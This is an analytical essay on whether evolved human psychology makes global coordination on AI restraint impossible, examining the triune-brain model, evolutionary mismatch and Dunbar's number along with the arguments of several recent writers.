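# Does evolved human psychology rule out global coordination on AI?

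## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing so fast that some of the people who build it want it to slow down. Slowing it would take agreement between competing companies and countries. Some writers doubt that people can reach or keep such an agreement, because they think natural selection adapted human minds to life in small, rival bands and left them badly equipped for anything larger. The idea draws on evolutionary biology, psychology and moral philosophy. It has several versions, some stronger than others, and its proponents do not always distinguish them.

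The fatalist claim is that evolved human psychology makes worldwide restraint on AI impossible, not just difficult. Evolved psychology means the tendencies in how people think, feel and learn that natural selection helped to shape. Restraint means choosing to limit AI systems that one could build, to build them more slowly, or not to build them at all. Global coordination means that enough states and companies agree to restraint and comply with the agreement for restraint to hold. It need not include every person or state.

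### Wilson's remark and its use

Writers who argue this way often quote a remark that the biologist Edward O. Wilson made on 9 September 2009, when he appeared with James Watson at Harvard's Sanders Theatre (Harvard Gazette, *Wilson, Watson reflect on past trials, future directions*, 2009). The moderator, Robert Krulwich, asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, Wilson replied, "Yes, if we are honest and smart," and then said that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology." He called this terrifically dangerous and close to a point of crisis. Whitney's *Scientists Recount Their Shared Pasts*, in *The Harvard Crimson*, gives slightly different wording ("Middle Age institutions") and names the crises as climate change and the loss of biodiversity. Neither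 the Harvard Magazine report nor the Crimson report mentions AI.

People who repeat Wilson's line tend to drop the "yes" in front of it and attend only to its first third, which is about emotions. Emotions may be old and slow to change, but Wilson also complained about institutions, which people redesign.

People have also used the line in debates on AI. The futurist Gerd Leonhard adapted it for the title of a film, *Stone Age Emotions. Outmoded Institutions. Godlike AI. What Could Go Wrong?* The idea is older than Wilson. *The old savage in the new civilization v. 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title and theme from Fosdick, who wrote about the machines of the industrial age.

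Philosophers had by then turned the thought into an argument. In their article *Unfit for the future* (2012), Savulescu and Persson point out that people spent most of some 150,000 years in small, close-knit groups, working with primitive tools and sometimes competing with other groups. They say evolution adapted people's moral dispositions, as well as their bodies, to that world. Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) says human beings are therefore "not by nature equipped with a moral psychology that empowers them to cope" with modern dangers (quoted in Andersson, *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed*, 2014). A review on Kaj Sotala's website, *Book review* (2012), puts the thesis more mildly, saying it is "currently very unlikely" that everyone will make the sacrifices that dangers such as climate change and weapons of mass destruction call for. As a remedy,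 the book proposes changing human moral motivation by "radical enhancement".

Andersson objects that moral enhancement would fail because people too short-sighted and partial to deal with climate change are also unlikely to support a programme to correct those traits. More generally, anyone who argues that human limitations are severe enough to rule out restraint has to explain why those limitations don't also rule out the proposed remedy.

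### Three recent versions

The most biological account comes from Ivliev, whose series of essays accompanies a paper called "Warped Wetware" ("wetware" is slang for the brain). The essays were posted in July 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. In *Wetware's Default*, Ivliev starts from a "biological bedrock". Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution favoured quick rules of thumb over slower reasoning that uses more. Human lives and careers are also short, so people give very little weight to distant and abstract risks. Economists call a related pattern hyperbolic discounting, in which people mark down a reward steeply for a short delay and then more gently for each further delay. Ivliev argues that the same bias shapes companies focused on quarterly earnings and governments focused on the next election, and that this leads to a race in which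 no developer dares to wait.

Ivliev's argument is weak where it moves from how brains work to how money is spent. It compares the $109.1 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with the $276 million that the US National Institutes of Health gave to work on the ethics of AI in medicine, a ratio of nearly 400 to 1. But the smaller figure covers only one agency's spending in one field, and we would expect investors hoping for large profits to spend the larger sum whether or not their brains discount the future too steeply.

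Ivliev calls the bias a baseline that is "not immutable" and names cases in which people overcame it: the Dutch water boards, Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The essay then gives three reasons why AI is different. The older dangers were easy to measure, cooperation did not mean giving ground to a rival, and the hazards changed slowly enough for lawmakers to keep up. All three may well be true, and later sections return to them, but none is a fact about the brain. The diplomats who agreed the Montreal Protocol had the same evolved minds as the people who now build AI, so evolved psychology cannot explain why one effort should succeed and the other fail.

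Within days the tone hardened, with Ivliev (2025) writing in *An Executive Briefing on the Architecture of a Systemic Crisis* that "voluntary change is impossible" and that the rational course is to prepare for crisis. The briefing also lists what governments, companies and investors should do at once, from licences for large training runs to independent audits. So "impossible" applies to restraint that companies adopt of their own accord, and Ivliev recommends that states impose restraint instead.

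Mike Brooks, a clinical psychologist in Texas, attributes the problem to perception. In his *Psychology Today* column *Our Evolutionary Blindness to the AI Revolution* (2026), he quotes Wilson and argues that brains evolved to notice a snake in the grass or an angry face, but that exponential change, systemic risk and abstract dangers are "invisible to us". People then slide, he argues, from "I can't imagine this happening" to "this can't happen".

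Even if all of that is right, it concerns what people notice, while the fatalist claim concerns what they can do together. People who see a danger clearly may still keep going because their rivals have not stopped. Brooks seems to recognise this. *Who Controls AI When We Can't Control Ourselves?* (Brooks, 2026) compares AI developers with the captain of the Titanic, and reports that the British inquiry traced the practice of steaming fast through ice to commercial competition and the public's taste for quick crossings, both of which are incentives. The essay also reports that more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies had signed a petition for restraint, so at least some people saw the danger. It suggests that American and Chinese fears of losing control "could bring us together", which is close to the opposite of fatalism. The delusion Brooks attacks is the certainty that humans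 can control AI for ever.

Robert Wright, a journalist who has written several books on evolution and human nature, comes closest to addressing rival groups. His book *The God Test* (2026) argues that humanity has to get through the AI revolution as something like a single community. In an interview on *Lawfare*'s podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright 2026), he says that natural selection left people with self-righteous biases that make us think we are right and our adversary is wrong, and think the same about our nation and theirs. He calls these biases the psychology of tribalism and gives them as "one reason" the challenge is so steep. His remedy is cognitive empathy, which means working out how things look from the other side without necessarily sharing its feelings or agreeing that it is right. Meditation is one way to develop cognitive empathy, and the one he has used most.

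Wright's main example concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Many people in Washington assume that China would use it to impose its own system of government on other countries. Wright suspects that this is partly projection, since the United States has often tried to do the same. He may be right, but cognitive empathy might confirm a true fear about a rival's aims as well as remove a false one. Alan Rozenshtein, the interviewer, argues that even the fiercest China hawks would agree that cooperation would be good if they could get it, so the question is whether institutions can make it safe. Part of Wright's answer is international governance, as decentralised as the technology allows, and he thinks the United States and China could achieve a lot by themselves. He expects all of this to be difficult but does not call it impossible.

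### Who says outright that it cannot be done?

The strict claim is rarer than the loose one. People who call a pause impossible usually have a reason other than evolved psychology. In ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, Greg Benson of the software company SnapLogic says that "a pause is virtually impossible at this point" because the technology moves too fast and has become too easy to get hold of. Others treat superintelligence as inevitable, as Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) find many of its leading proponents do in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*. This is technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever people decide, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how human psychology evolved.

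*Why the FLI Open Letter Won't Work* comes closer. It is a commentary on the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems. The commentary says that experts can warn as much as they like, but "we don't seem to learn that way". That is a remark about what people are like, though the same passage gives money as the likely motive for the companies' behaviour.

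AI executives and researchers who say they cannot slow down blame the race they are in, not evolved psychology, though they may be sincere or making excuses. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) described executives and researchers who thought they could not safely slow the race on their own and were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everybody. *Stop AI now*, an essay on LessWrong, similarly observes that the builders say they would slow down if they could, but nobody seems to be in a position to make that decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also changed his view too quickly for evolution to explain the change. In 2023 he argued that stopping altogether was not an option, as Reason (2023) reported. By the summer of 2026, in Brooks's account, he was saying that the industry might need to "pace the rate of AI development".

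### What restraint would involve, and who would have to agree

Whether restraint lies beyond human powers depends on what it asks of people. Developers train the most capable AI systems on very large numbers of specialised chips in a small number of enormous data centres, and most practical proposals aim at that equipment. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* calls a limit on the supply of GPUs, the chips in question, the most prominent of the proposals for a pause, though not the only one. Ivliev's list gives an idea of the rest:

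- a licence for any training run above a certain size
- a cap on the electric power a data centre may draw until independent auditors have passed it
- an identity code on every advanced chip that nobody can forge, so that inspectors can trace where the chips go
- tests by outsiders before a company releases a model

The last three are also forms of verification, meaning ways for the parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it.

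Global coordination on AI would require agreement among a few parties: the companies that can afford to train leading systems, the states that host them (above all the United States and China) and the makers of advanced chips. *Wetware's Default* puts a single firm's share of the AI chip market at over 75 per cent and the sums needed to compete at hundreds of billions of dollars. Agreement would depend mainly on a small number of leaders, not on persuading eight billion people to act against their instincts, although each leader answers to shareholders, voters, party colleagues or generals.

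Openly published models and the need to check compliance both lengthen the list. Some developers publish their models' trained weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download, alter and run them. Brooks recounts that the US government had one powerful model switched off in 2026, and that comparable models with open weights, including the Chinese Kimi K3, appeared abroad within days. An agreement about future systems can therefore have few parties only if they include the developers who publish weights, and it does little about models already released. Wright expects checking compliance to be much harder than it was with nuclear arms, because a country would need to know that others were not developing certain kinds of AI.

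### The argument in numbered premises

None of the authors above sets the fatalist argument out in full. Put together from their materials, it runs like this:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds in small bands, which often competed with one another.
2. That shaping fixes the limits of human cooperation today, and no custom, law or institution can move them.
3. Restraint on AI requires cooperation beyond those limits.
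4. Therefore restraint on AI cannot happen.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Premises 2 and 3 are enough to yield 4. Premise 1 is meant to make premise 2 believable, but it supports it less than one might think, because the origin of a trait does not determine how flexible the trait is. For example, humans did not evolve to read, but children learn to do it with a teacher and a few years, using abilities that evolved for other purposes.

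Premise 1 is a question for archaeologists, anthropologists and geneticists, who can say how large the bands were, how much they fought and how much has changed since. Most of the evidence offered for the claim concerns this premise, which is also the easiest for an opponent to grant.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, evolution influences how people cooperate. Hardly anybody denies that, and it doesn't imply that global coordination is impossible. On the strong reading, evolution sets fixed limits on cooperation. This does support the conclusion, but it is exactly what a fatalist would have to prove. Much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between the two readings. Evolutionary mismatch, the idea that a trait which served our ancestors works badly in present surroundings, supports only the weak reading, since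 a trait can work badly without failing entirely. Biologists also dispute whether people have Stone Age minds poorly suited to the modern world, as Scientific American reported of a paper by Kevin Laland and colleagues.

Several kinds of evidence could support or refute the strong reading. Comparisons with other primates might show a limit on the size of human groups. Experiments can measure how much people favour their own side or neglect distant dangers, and whether different rules change the result. Historical evidence is the most direct, because it shows whether strangers and enemies have cooperated on a large scale, and why.

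Premise 3 is about the AI industry and diplomacy, and it could be false even if premise 2 were true. If humans could not cooperate in large numbers, a few dozen decision-makers might still be few enough to reach an agreement, provided they could get their own organisations to follow it. The relevant evidence is how many parties are needed, how well compliance can be verified and how earlier attempts to hold back a dangerous technology turned out.

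### Impossible, unlikely, or harder than it would otherwise be

"We can't coordinate on AI" may mean that coordination is impossible, that it is unlikely, or that human psychology makes it harder. Different evidence counts against each of these claims.

The claim that human psychology makes this kind of cooperation impossible implies that it never happens, so one clear case is enough to refute it. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay against the inevitability of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), uses this reasoning in a section headed "Existence Proofs For Restraint". The term comes from mathematics, where one example of a thing proves that it can exist.

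The case has to be comparable, though people can reasonably disagree about what that requires. Cooperation between neighbours who share a well doesn't show that rival powers can cooperate. A good test case would have states that distrusted one another, a technology that offered them real advantages, a danger that most people had never experienced, and compliance that lasted for years. A fatalist can always reply that AI is harder in some other way, as Ivliev does about the Montreal Protocol. That is a fair reply, but it supports the fatalist claim only if the added difficulty prevents cooperation because of how human minds evolved. If the problem is instead that cheating is profitable and hard to detect, it comes from the situation, and better inspection might fix it.

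A single success would not refute the claim that coordination is unlikely, since the claim would still hold if ten attempts failed for every one that succeeded. Supporting it requires either a count of attempts or a reason to expect failure in this case. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* gives a reason. A developer close to a very powerful system has to choose between an uncertain disaster if it continues and a certain loss if it stops, and it also worries that a competitor will continue regardless. The essay predicts that developers under that much pressure will convince themselves it is safe to continue. Such wishful thinking is surely part of human psychology. But the essay also concludes that a pause would be easier to get sooner, before the stakes rise, so people with the same psychology could do better or worse at coordinating depending on when they try.

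The third claim is that people would find restraint on AI easier if they were, say, less partial to their own side or felt distant dangers more keenly. This could be true even if coordination was likely, or succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty would have an 80 per cent chance among perfectly impartial and far-sighted people and has a 60 per cent chance among actual ones. Psychology then lowers the odds substantially, but the treaty is still more likely than not. Now suppose that the chances are 10 per cent and 8 per cent. The treaty will probably fail, but removing human bias entirely would add only two points, and anyone who wanted the treaty would do better to work on the other obstacles, which account for 90 points.

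## Do modern people think with a primitive brain?

If evolution sets fixed limits on human cooperation, as the fatalist argument requires, something in the brain must impose them. The popular candidate is the "lizard brain", an ancient organ that supposedly survives inside the modern human brain and takes over when people are frightened or angry. On this view, a treaty relies on reason, the newest and weakest part of the mind, and will fail as soon as instinct opposes it. The idea comes from the American physician and neuroscientist Paul MacLean (1913–2007), who called it the triune brain, meaning three brains in one.

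### MacLean's three brains

In *The Brain's Generation Gap* (1973), MacLean divided the human forebrain into three formations and matched each to a stage of evolution. The oldest, which he traced to reptiles, consists mainly of the basal ganglia, large clumps of nerve cells deep in the forebrain. He suspected that it ran instinctive routines such as choosing a home site, defending territory, hunting, mating and forming hierarchies. The second, from early mammals, is the limbic system, a border of older cortex around the brain stem and the structures connected to it. MacLean thought it produced the emotional feelings that guide self-preservation and reproduction. The third is the neocortex, the outer sheet that expanded greatly in humans, which he credited with reading, writing, arithmetic and abstract thought.

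MacLean believed early on that the older layers of the brain often dominate the newer ones, though having three layers does not by itself imply this. *Lucky Triune Brain* (2017), by the historian Claudio Pogliano, quotes a 1949 paper in which MacLean wrote that intellect depends on the newest part of the brain while "a relatively crude and primitive system" still dominates emotional behaviour. Seizures in the limbic system tend to stay there and not to involve the neocortex directly, and MacLean later took this as a sign that the two systems can run separately. He called the split "schizophysiology" and thought it might help explain why people feel one thing and think another.

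MacLean also experimented on squirrel monkeys. Males of one variety threaten their own reflection with a genital display, which the species also uses in courtship and greeting. He removed parts of their brains and checked whether they still displayed. Removing large parts of the two mammalian formations often had no visible effect, but after damage to one part of the reptilian formation, some monkeys stopped displaying for weeks or months. He concluded that this region might store behaviour typical of the species.

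The result is narrow. When MacLean put the same monkeys among others, they could still defend themselves and even overpower the dominant animal, so they had lost a ritual and not aggression in general. And a part of the brain that monkeys need for a ritual isn't necessarily left over from reptiles.

MacLean thought the three brains could function somewhat independently, but he also wrote that they "are in no sense separate, autonomous entities", a qualification that popular accounts left out.

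### How the lizard brain became famous

The astronomer Carl Sagan heard MacLean speak at a conference in 1971 and presented the model to a huge audience in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which won a Pulitzer Prize. Sagan offered it as speculation, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, but readers took it as fact. Even Cory's sympathetic appraisal, *MacLean's Triune Brain Concept* (1999), calls Sagan's treatment overly dramatic and simplified. Pogliano reports that MacLean told a workshop that one of the worst things in the world is to be "discovered" by the popular media.

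The model fit what people already believed. Plato had divided the soul into three parts, Freud had divided the mind into three, and losing your temper can feel like something else taking charge. The model has also lasted. In 2020, Salon's *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* reported that Elon Musk had described the lower brain as the "boss" that issues directives to the upper one.

Some readers drew a conclusion close to the fatalist claim. Kirkus Reviews' review of Arthur Koestler's *JANUS* reports that he gave *Homo sapiens* a low life expectancy and blamed poor communication between the neocortex and the older brains. MacLean himself reached almost the opposite conclusion. His *Evolution of the Psychencephalon* (1982) suggests that the newer parts of the brain extend a parent's concern for the family to the rest of the species and finally to the whole biosphere. Since Koestler and MacLean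 drew such different conclusions from the same anatomy, the triune model would not have settled how far humans can cooperate, even if it had been correct.

### Why neuroscientists rejected it

The belief that evolution laid new brain structures over old ones is incorrect. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) describes it as long discredited among neurobiologists, and reports that researchers who study the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject it. The belief has lasted longer in psychology. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen sampled 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Of the 14 that mentioned brain evolution, 86 per cent (12 books) contained at least one error of this kind, according to the passage that Salon quotes. The sample is small and newer editions may be better, but it helps to explain why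 so many educated people still believe in a "lizard brain".

Lizards and humans descend from a common ancestor, and both lines have kept evolving since they split, so a modern lizard's brain is no more ancient than a modern human's. The triune brain model instead ranks living animals on a ladder, with the reptile at the bottom, the early mammal above it and the human at the top. McGill University's *The Triune Brain/Limbic System Model* points out that almost nothing is known about how the common ancestor's brain was built. Comparing lizard and human brains therefore cannot by itself show which features came first.

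Evolution also did not add the layers in MacLean's order. The basal ganglia, his reptilian core, were already present in the earliest jawed fish, as Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* notes. Reptiles, too, have a well-developed cortex, which anatomists long missed because they misidentified part of it. The reptilian forebrain contains a large mass of neurons called the dorsal ventricular ridge, which lies about where mammals have the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that helps control movement. Anatomists assumed the two were the same, so reptiles seemed to have a huge centre for instinct and hardly any cortex. Later researchers examined the ridge's chemistry and connections and found that it belongs to the cortex.

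Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which evolved through changes in the proportions of the snout, not as a new part on top of it. Similarly, all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, and species differ in how large those regions are and how far they extend. The parts that supposedly stayed the same have also changed. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* (2023) reports clusters of nerve cells in the human brainstem that do not appear in other species.

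One exception to this sharing gives MacLean's theory a little support. The Papez circuit, a loop of connections that inspired his idea of an emotional brain, is absent in fish and amphibians and only rudimentary in reptiles, so early mammals did add something to the brain. But some cells at every stage of the circuit respond to the position of the head rather than to emotion, and McGill University associates the circuit's appearance more with mammals' movement than with their emotions.

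That leaves the division of labour between feeling and thinking, which matters most for the fatalist claim, since instinct can only overrule reason if the two are separate enough to compete. Steffen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt it:

- During an emotional response the amygdala and other limbic structures are active, but so are parts of the cortex and the brainstem.
- The hippocampus counts as limbic, yet it works mainly on memory, which is closer to thinking than to feeling.
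- In the cingulate cortex, a region that researchers once split into an emotional part and a cognitive part, the two kinds of response turn out to be interconnected.
- No fear circuit lies dormant until danger switches it on. Brain networks are always active to some degree, and what changes is how active each one is relative to the rest.

Neuroanatomists disagree about what the limbic system includes. One of them, Helmut Wicht, has joked that asking a roomful of serious colleagues to define it leads to a brawl.

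Emotion also helps people deal with one another. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* cites research in which emotion contributes critically to making social decisions and working out what others are thinking. If that is right, people do not have to suppress their feelings to cooperate. Someone who felt nothing would have little reason to resent a cheat or fear a disaster that threatened both sides.

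### What can be said for MacLean

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who knew MacLean, told Pogliano that MacLean's model rested on an outdated view of evolution as progress, but that "theories don't have to be right to be useful" and this one had led to useful research. He is probably right, but the usefulness of the research doesn't show that people have a lizard brain.

A more substantial defence comes from the study of animal emotion. Jaak Panksepp, who founded affective neuroscience, argued that all mammals share old emotional systems below the cortex and that these come before thought. *Cross-Cultural Affective Neuroscience* describes his theory as largely in line with MacLean's. McGill University rejects the three layers but accepts that some brain structures are older than others and that mammals have preserved certain circuits for fear and for pleasure. It is also reasonable to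 describe brain evolution as a series of steps. *Five Breakthroughs* (2021) does so, from the first animals with a left and a right side to *Homo sapiens*, and calls the result a "first approximation".

These claims are compatible with the evidence from Steffen and colleagues. A circuit can be old and important for fear while also being constantly active and closely connected to the rest of the brain. So a person can reasonably hold that human fear has ancient roots shared with rats.

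Old brain circuits support fatalism less than they seem to, because a circuit's age does not determine how much power it has. The brainstem drives breathing and is as old as any part of the vertebrate brain, yet singers and divers learn to control their breath, although they can't hold it forever. Old circuits may well impose real limits, but finding them requires testing what people can do.

Talking as if it were settled that modern people think with a primitive brain can also do practical harm. Strang (2024), in *Art therapy and neuroscience*, warns therapists that attributing a client's behaviour to a "reptilian brain" implies that the client has no choice about it, and that some people use this language to avoid changing. Governments and companies could use it in the same way.

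### The Stone Age brain

Someone could reject the triune brain and still argue that the human brain is out of date, because the entire brain, including the cortex, evolved among hunter-gatherers and has had no time to adjust to cities, states and computers. Steffen and colleagues, who reject the triune brain themselves, accept part of this argument. They hold that people lived in hunter-gatherer bands for most of their evolutionary history and that present human adaptations result from that experience.

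This is the argument from evolutionary mismatch, which Li, van Vugt and Colarelli presented to psychologists in a 2018 article, *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*. The clearest human example is the sickle-cell variant. People who inherit one copy have some resistance to malaria, while people who inherit two develop a serious disease. Where malaria was common, carriers survived more often, so the variant spread despite the disease. Many of their descendants now live in countries without malaria, where the variant no longer benefits them but they still risk having a child with the disease.

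Biologists have checked every part of that explanation. They know the gene, the ancestral danger, the benefit and the present harm. Explanations of mental traits are much harder to check. Suppose that people neglect distant dangers because their ancestors gained nothing by worrying about them. To show that this is a mismatch, a researcher would have to show that the tendency evolved and that people do not simply learn it, that it was useful in the past, and that it does harm today. No single gene accounts for it, and behaviour rarely leaves fossils. Mismatch may still be the right explanation for some psychological tendencies, but most such accounts are plausible and lack evidence for one or two of these points.

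The sickle-cell example also shows that a mismatch in DNA, about as fixed as a trait can be, can affect people very differently depending on where they live. Where doctors screen newborns and treat the disease, children who would once have died young now grow up.

### Högberg's attack on the idea

Some critics want to drop the concept of mismatch altogether. In *Becoming human in the age of AI* (January 2026), the archaeologist Anders Högberg calls the Stone Age brain a myth and argues that the concept of mismatch misleads people into imagining a brain designed for one fixed way of life. He thinks the capacity to adapt is what defines human beings. His essay is theoretical and presents no new data, so it depends on the evidence it cites, which varies in quality.

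Högberg argues that human brains can hardly suit only one environment, since people live on every continent, in deserts and on permafrost. People settled most of those places while they were still hunter-gatherers, largely by learning and teaching one another how to make clothes, shelters and weapons. This is good evidence that people are very flexible in coping with nature, but it is weaker evidence of flexibility in coping with rivals, which an agreement on AI would demand.

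He then argues that the brain kept evolving after modern humans appeared. He cites research by Marlize Lombard, who links bowhunting and similar skills to improvements in attention that may have begun about 160,000 years ago and reached the modern range by about 100,000 years ago. But 100,000 years ago was still well within the Stone Age. If human attention reached its modern range then, people today do have a Stone Age brain in that respect, and the evidence supports Högberg's opponents more than him.

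Neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to change with experience, gives him firmer support. Strang explains that activity changes the size and number of the contacts between nerve cells, and that the effects can be large enough to measure in the thickness of the cortex or the amount of grey matter. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it rules out the idea that hunter-gatherer life fixed the brain's wiring permanently. But plasticity works within a lifetime, and children inherit the ability to learn, not what their parents learned. It also has no fixed direction, so people can learn to hate foreigners as well as to trust them.

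Högberg's last argument is based on epigenetics, the study of changes that affect how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence. He says these changes may pass between generations and so let human biology adapt faster. The paper he cites for this is about autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own parts, not thought or behaviour.

The evidence for inherited epigenetic change in humans is thin. Bird (2024), in *Transgenerational epigenetic inheritance*, explains that mammals remove most of one important kind of epigenetic mark from their DNA in sperm, eggs and early embryos, so little of it can be passed on. He also reviews the best-known human studies. One reported that famine in Sweden had affected the health of the victims' grandchildren, but when other researchers repeated the work with many more people, they did not find the original's prominent effects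 of paternal grandfathers on diabetes and heart disease. Another study, on the children of Holocaust survivors, was widely reported but had a sample of only 32 people.

*From Genetic Determinism to Epigenetic Regulation* (February 2026) is less sceptical than Bird. It counts a recent study by Mulligan as support for inheritance into the third generation, though it also calls the debate open. Third-generation effects are hard to interpret, however. When a pregnant woman goes hungry, the shortage also reaches the fetus and the germ cells inside it that may later produce her grandchildren. Effects in the grandchildren may therefore come from direct exposure rather than inheritance. *The Evolutionary Misfit* (December 2025) considers epigenetic inheritance biologically plausible but finds the evidence less consistent in humans than in other species.

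Even if the sceptics are wrong, epigenetics would add little to Högberg's argument. Most of the reported human cases involve harm, such as obesity, diabetes or poor memory, which would not help people adapt to new technology. He doesn't need epigenetics anyway, because teaching and imitation spread new behaviour faster than any known biological route and support his main point far better. One of Bird's complaints about the Swedish study is that it ignored the habits families hand down. The descendants of people who starved in the siege of Leningrad, for example, ate differently from other people, perhaps because of what they learned at home.

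Högberg is right that human beings are not stuck with one way of life, but he goes too far when he concludes that they are "perfectly primed" to evolve together with AI. Being able to adapt does not guarantee that people will adapt well or soon enough. He also describes human thinking as in many respects uncertain and irrational, so he does not deny that people have biases.

### Biases without a lizard

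Refuting the triune model removes one supposed mechanism for the claim that evolved psychology rules out global coordination, but it does not show that human judgement is sound. People may favour their own side or discount the future even without a "reptilian" brain, and only experiments can show how strong these tendencies are.

In a familiar illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. It works even on people who know the trick and have measured the lines. The illusion is real, though no one attributes it to an older layer of the brain. Carpenters avoid cutting planks to the wrong length by using a tape measure, which prevents the mistake without removing the bias.

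Treaties, inspectors and courts may be unable to correct for rivalry between nations the way a tape measure corrects for errors in judging length, but brain anatomy cannot establish that. A fatalist who abandons the "lizard brain" argument has to find some other feature of the brain that limits cooperation. The obvious candidate is the brain's size, which one well-known theory says caps the number of people who can hold together as a group.

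## Does the brain limit human groups to about 150 people?

The best-known estimate of how many people a human brain can cope with is Dunbar's number, which puts the limit at about 150 stable relationships. Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of Oxford, compared the brains and group sizes of other primates and used the pattern to predict the group size for humans. If 150 were the limit for every kind of human group, it would be far too low for global coordination.

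The figure of 150 comes from the social brain hypothesis, the idea that primates evolved large brains because they live in complicated groups. The hypothesis may well be right even if nobody can predict the size of human groups from brain size.

### From monkeys to people

In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Dunbar compared social explanations of primate brains with ecological ones, such as the demands of finding food. Primates with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain lived in larger groups, but he found no such link with the ecological variables he tested. He suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and so how many relationships it can follow at once. For example, a monkey deciding whether to pick a fight benefits from knowing which allies its opponent has and whether they are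 likely to join in.

Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, then applied the pattern to people. He used the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of everything else in the brain. A human brain of 1,251.8 cubic centimetres has a neocortex of 1,006.5, which leaves 245.3 for the rest and gives a ratio of about 4.1. Across 36 genera (a genus is a set of closely related species), the ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in average group size. The line that fitted best was

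log N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log C

where N is the average group size, C is the neocortex ratio and the logarithms are to base 10. The logarithm of 4.1 is about 0.613. Multiplying it by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives about 2.170, which is the logarithm of 148. Dunbar reported 147.8, and popular accounts rounded it to 150.

No other primate has a ratio as high as the human 4.1, so Dunbar had to extend the line well beyond the animals it was based on. He acknowledged that statisticians frown on this and called the exercise exploratory. His 95 per cent interval for group size ran from 100 to 231, and his predictions from other brain measures ranged from 108 to 249.

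Monkeys and apes maintain their relationships by grooming one another, and those in larger groups spend more of the day on it. In the same paper, Dunbar fitted a line to this pattern and found that people in groups of 148 would have to groom for 42 per cent of the day. The highest figure on record for any other primate was about 19 per cent. He proposed that language evolved as a more efficient kind of grooming, since a person can talk to several people at once while doing something else. On his account, humans reached groups of about 150 because language got them past a limit on grooming time that still constrains other primates.

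### The 2021 reanalysis

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the analysis with more data and newer methods. They had neocortex measurements for 71 species and whole-brain weights for 142. They also used a family tree of the primates to correct for shared ancestry. Two species of baboon resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits from a recent ancestor, so treating them as independent data points overstates the evidence.

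The researchers' Bayesian models, which estimate how probable each possible group size is, gave average human group sizes between 69 and 109. Generalised least squares, a form of regression adjusted here for how closely species are related, gave averages between 16 and 42. The 95 per cent intervals were very wide, together running from about 4 to 520 for the Bayesian models and from about 2 to 336 for the regressions. The model that the researchers thought best suited to Dunbar's hypothesis gave an average of 69, with an interval from 4 to 292, a range that includes both families and villages.

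They also objected that Dunbar's method estimates an average, although people use the result as a maximum. Dunbar chose the average deliberately, because primate groups grow until they split. Groups at their largest are therefore unstable, and he thought the average was a better guide to the size the animals can sustain. This reasoning is sensible for monkeys but works less well for people, who can make rules to manage a growing group.

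Lindenfors and colleagues hoped their study would put an end to Dunbar's number. The study shows that the primate data cannot establish a limit of 150, but it cannot show that the figure is wrong, because 150 falls inside seven of the eight intervals in its main results.

### Dunbar's reply, worked through

Dunbar (2021) replied within days in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His ‘Number’ Still Counts*, where he accused the Stockholm researchers of an elementary mistake. He wrote that they had used ordinary regression, which gives 71 people, while his original method gives 158 from the same data. He set out the equations in a later essay (Dunbar, in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*), so anyone can redo the calculation with the human ratio of 4.1.

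| Animals and method | Equation for log N | Predicted human group |
|---|---|---|
| All primates, ordinary regression | 0.42 + 2.44 × log C | 82 |
| All primates, reduced major axis regression | 0.22 + 3.11 × log C | 132 |
| Apes only, ordinary regression | −0.90 + 4.97 × log C | 140 |
| Apes and humans, ordinary regression | −0.95 + 5.11 × log C | 152 |

The essay gives three of these predictions, and the 140 comes from its equation for apes. Calculating the second line by hand gives 134 because the printed coefficients are rounded. The slope, which is the number that multiplies log C, accounts for most of the difference between the predictions. If one primate has twice the neocortex ratio of another, the first line predicts a group about five times as large, and the ape line predicts one about 31 times as large.

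The slopes differ so much because the regression methods treat measurement error differently. Ordinary regression minimizes the errors in predicted group size and treats the brain measurements as exact. Random error in those measurements spreads the points sideways, which flattens the line. Humans are at the far right of the graph, where a flatter line predicts a smaller group. Reduced major axis regression allows for error in both the brain measurements and group size, and produces a steeper line.

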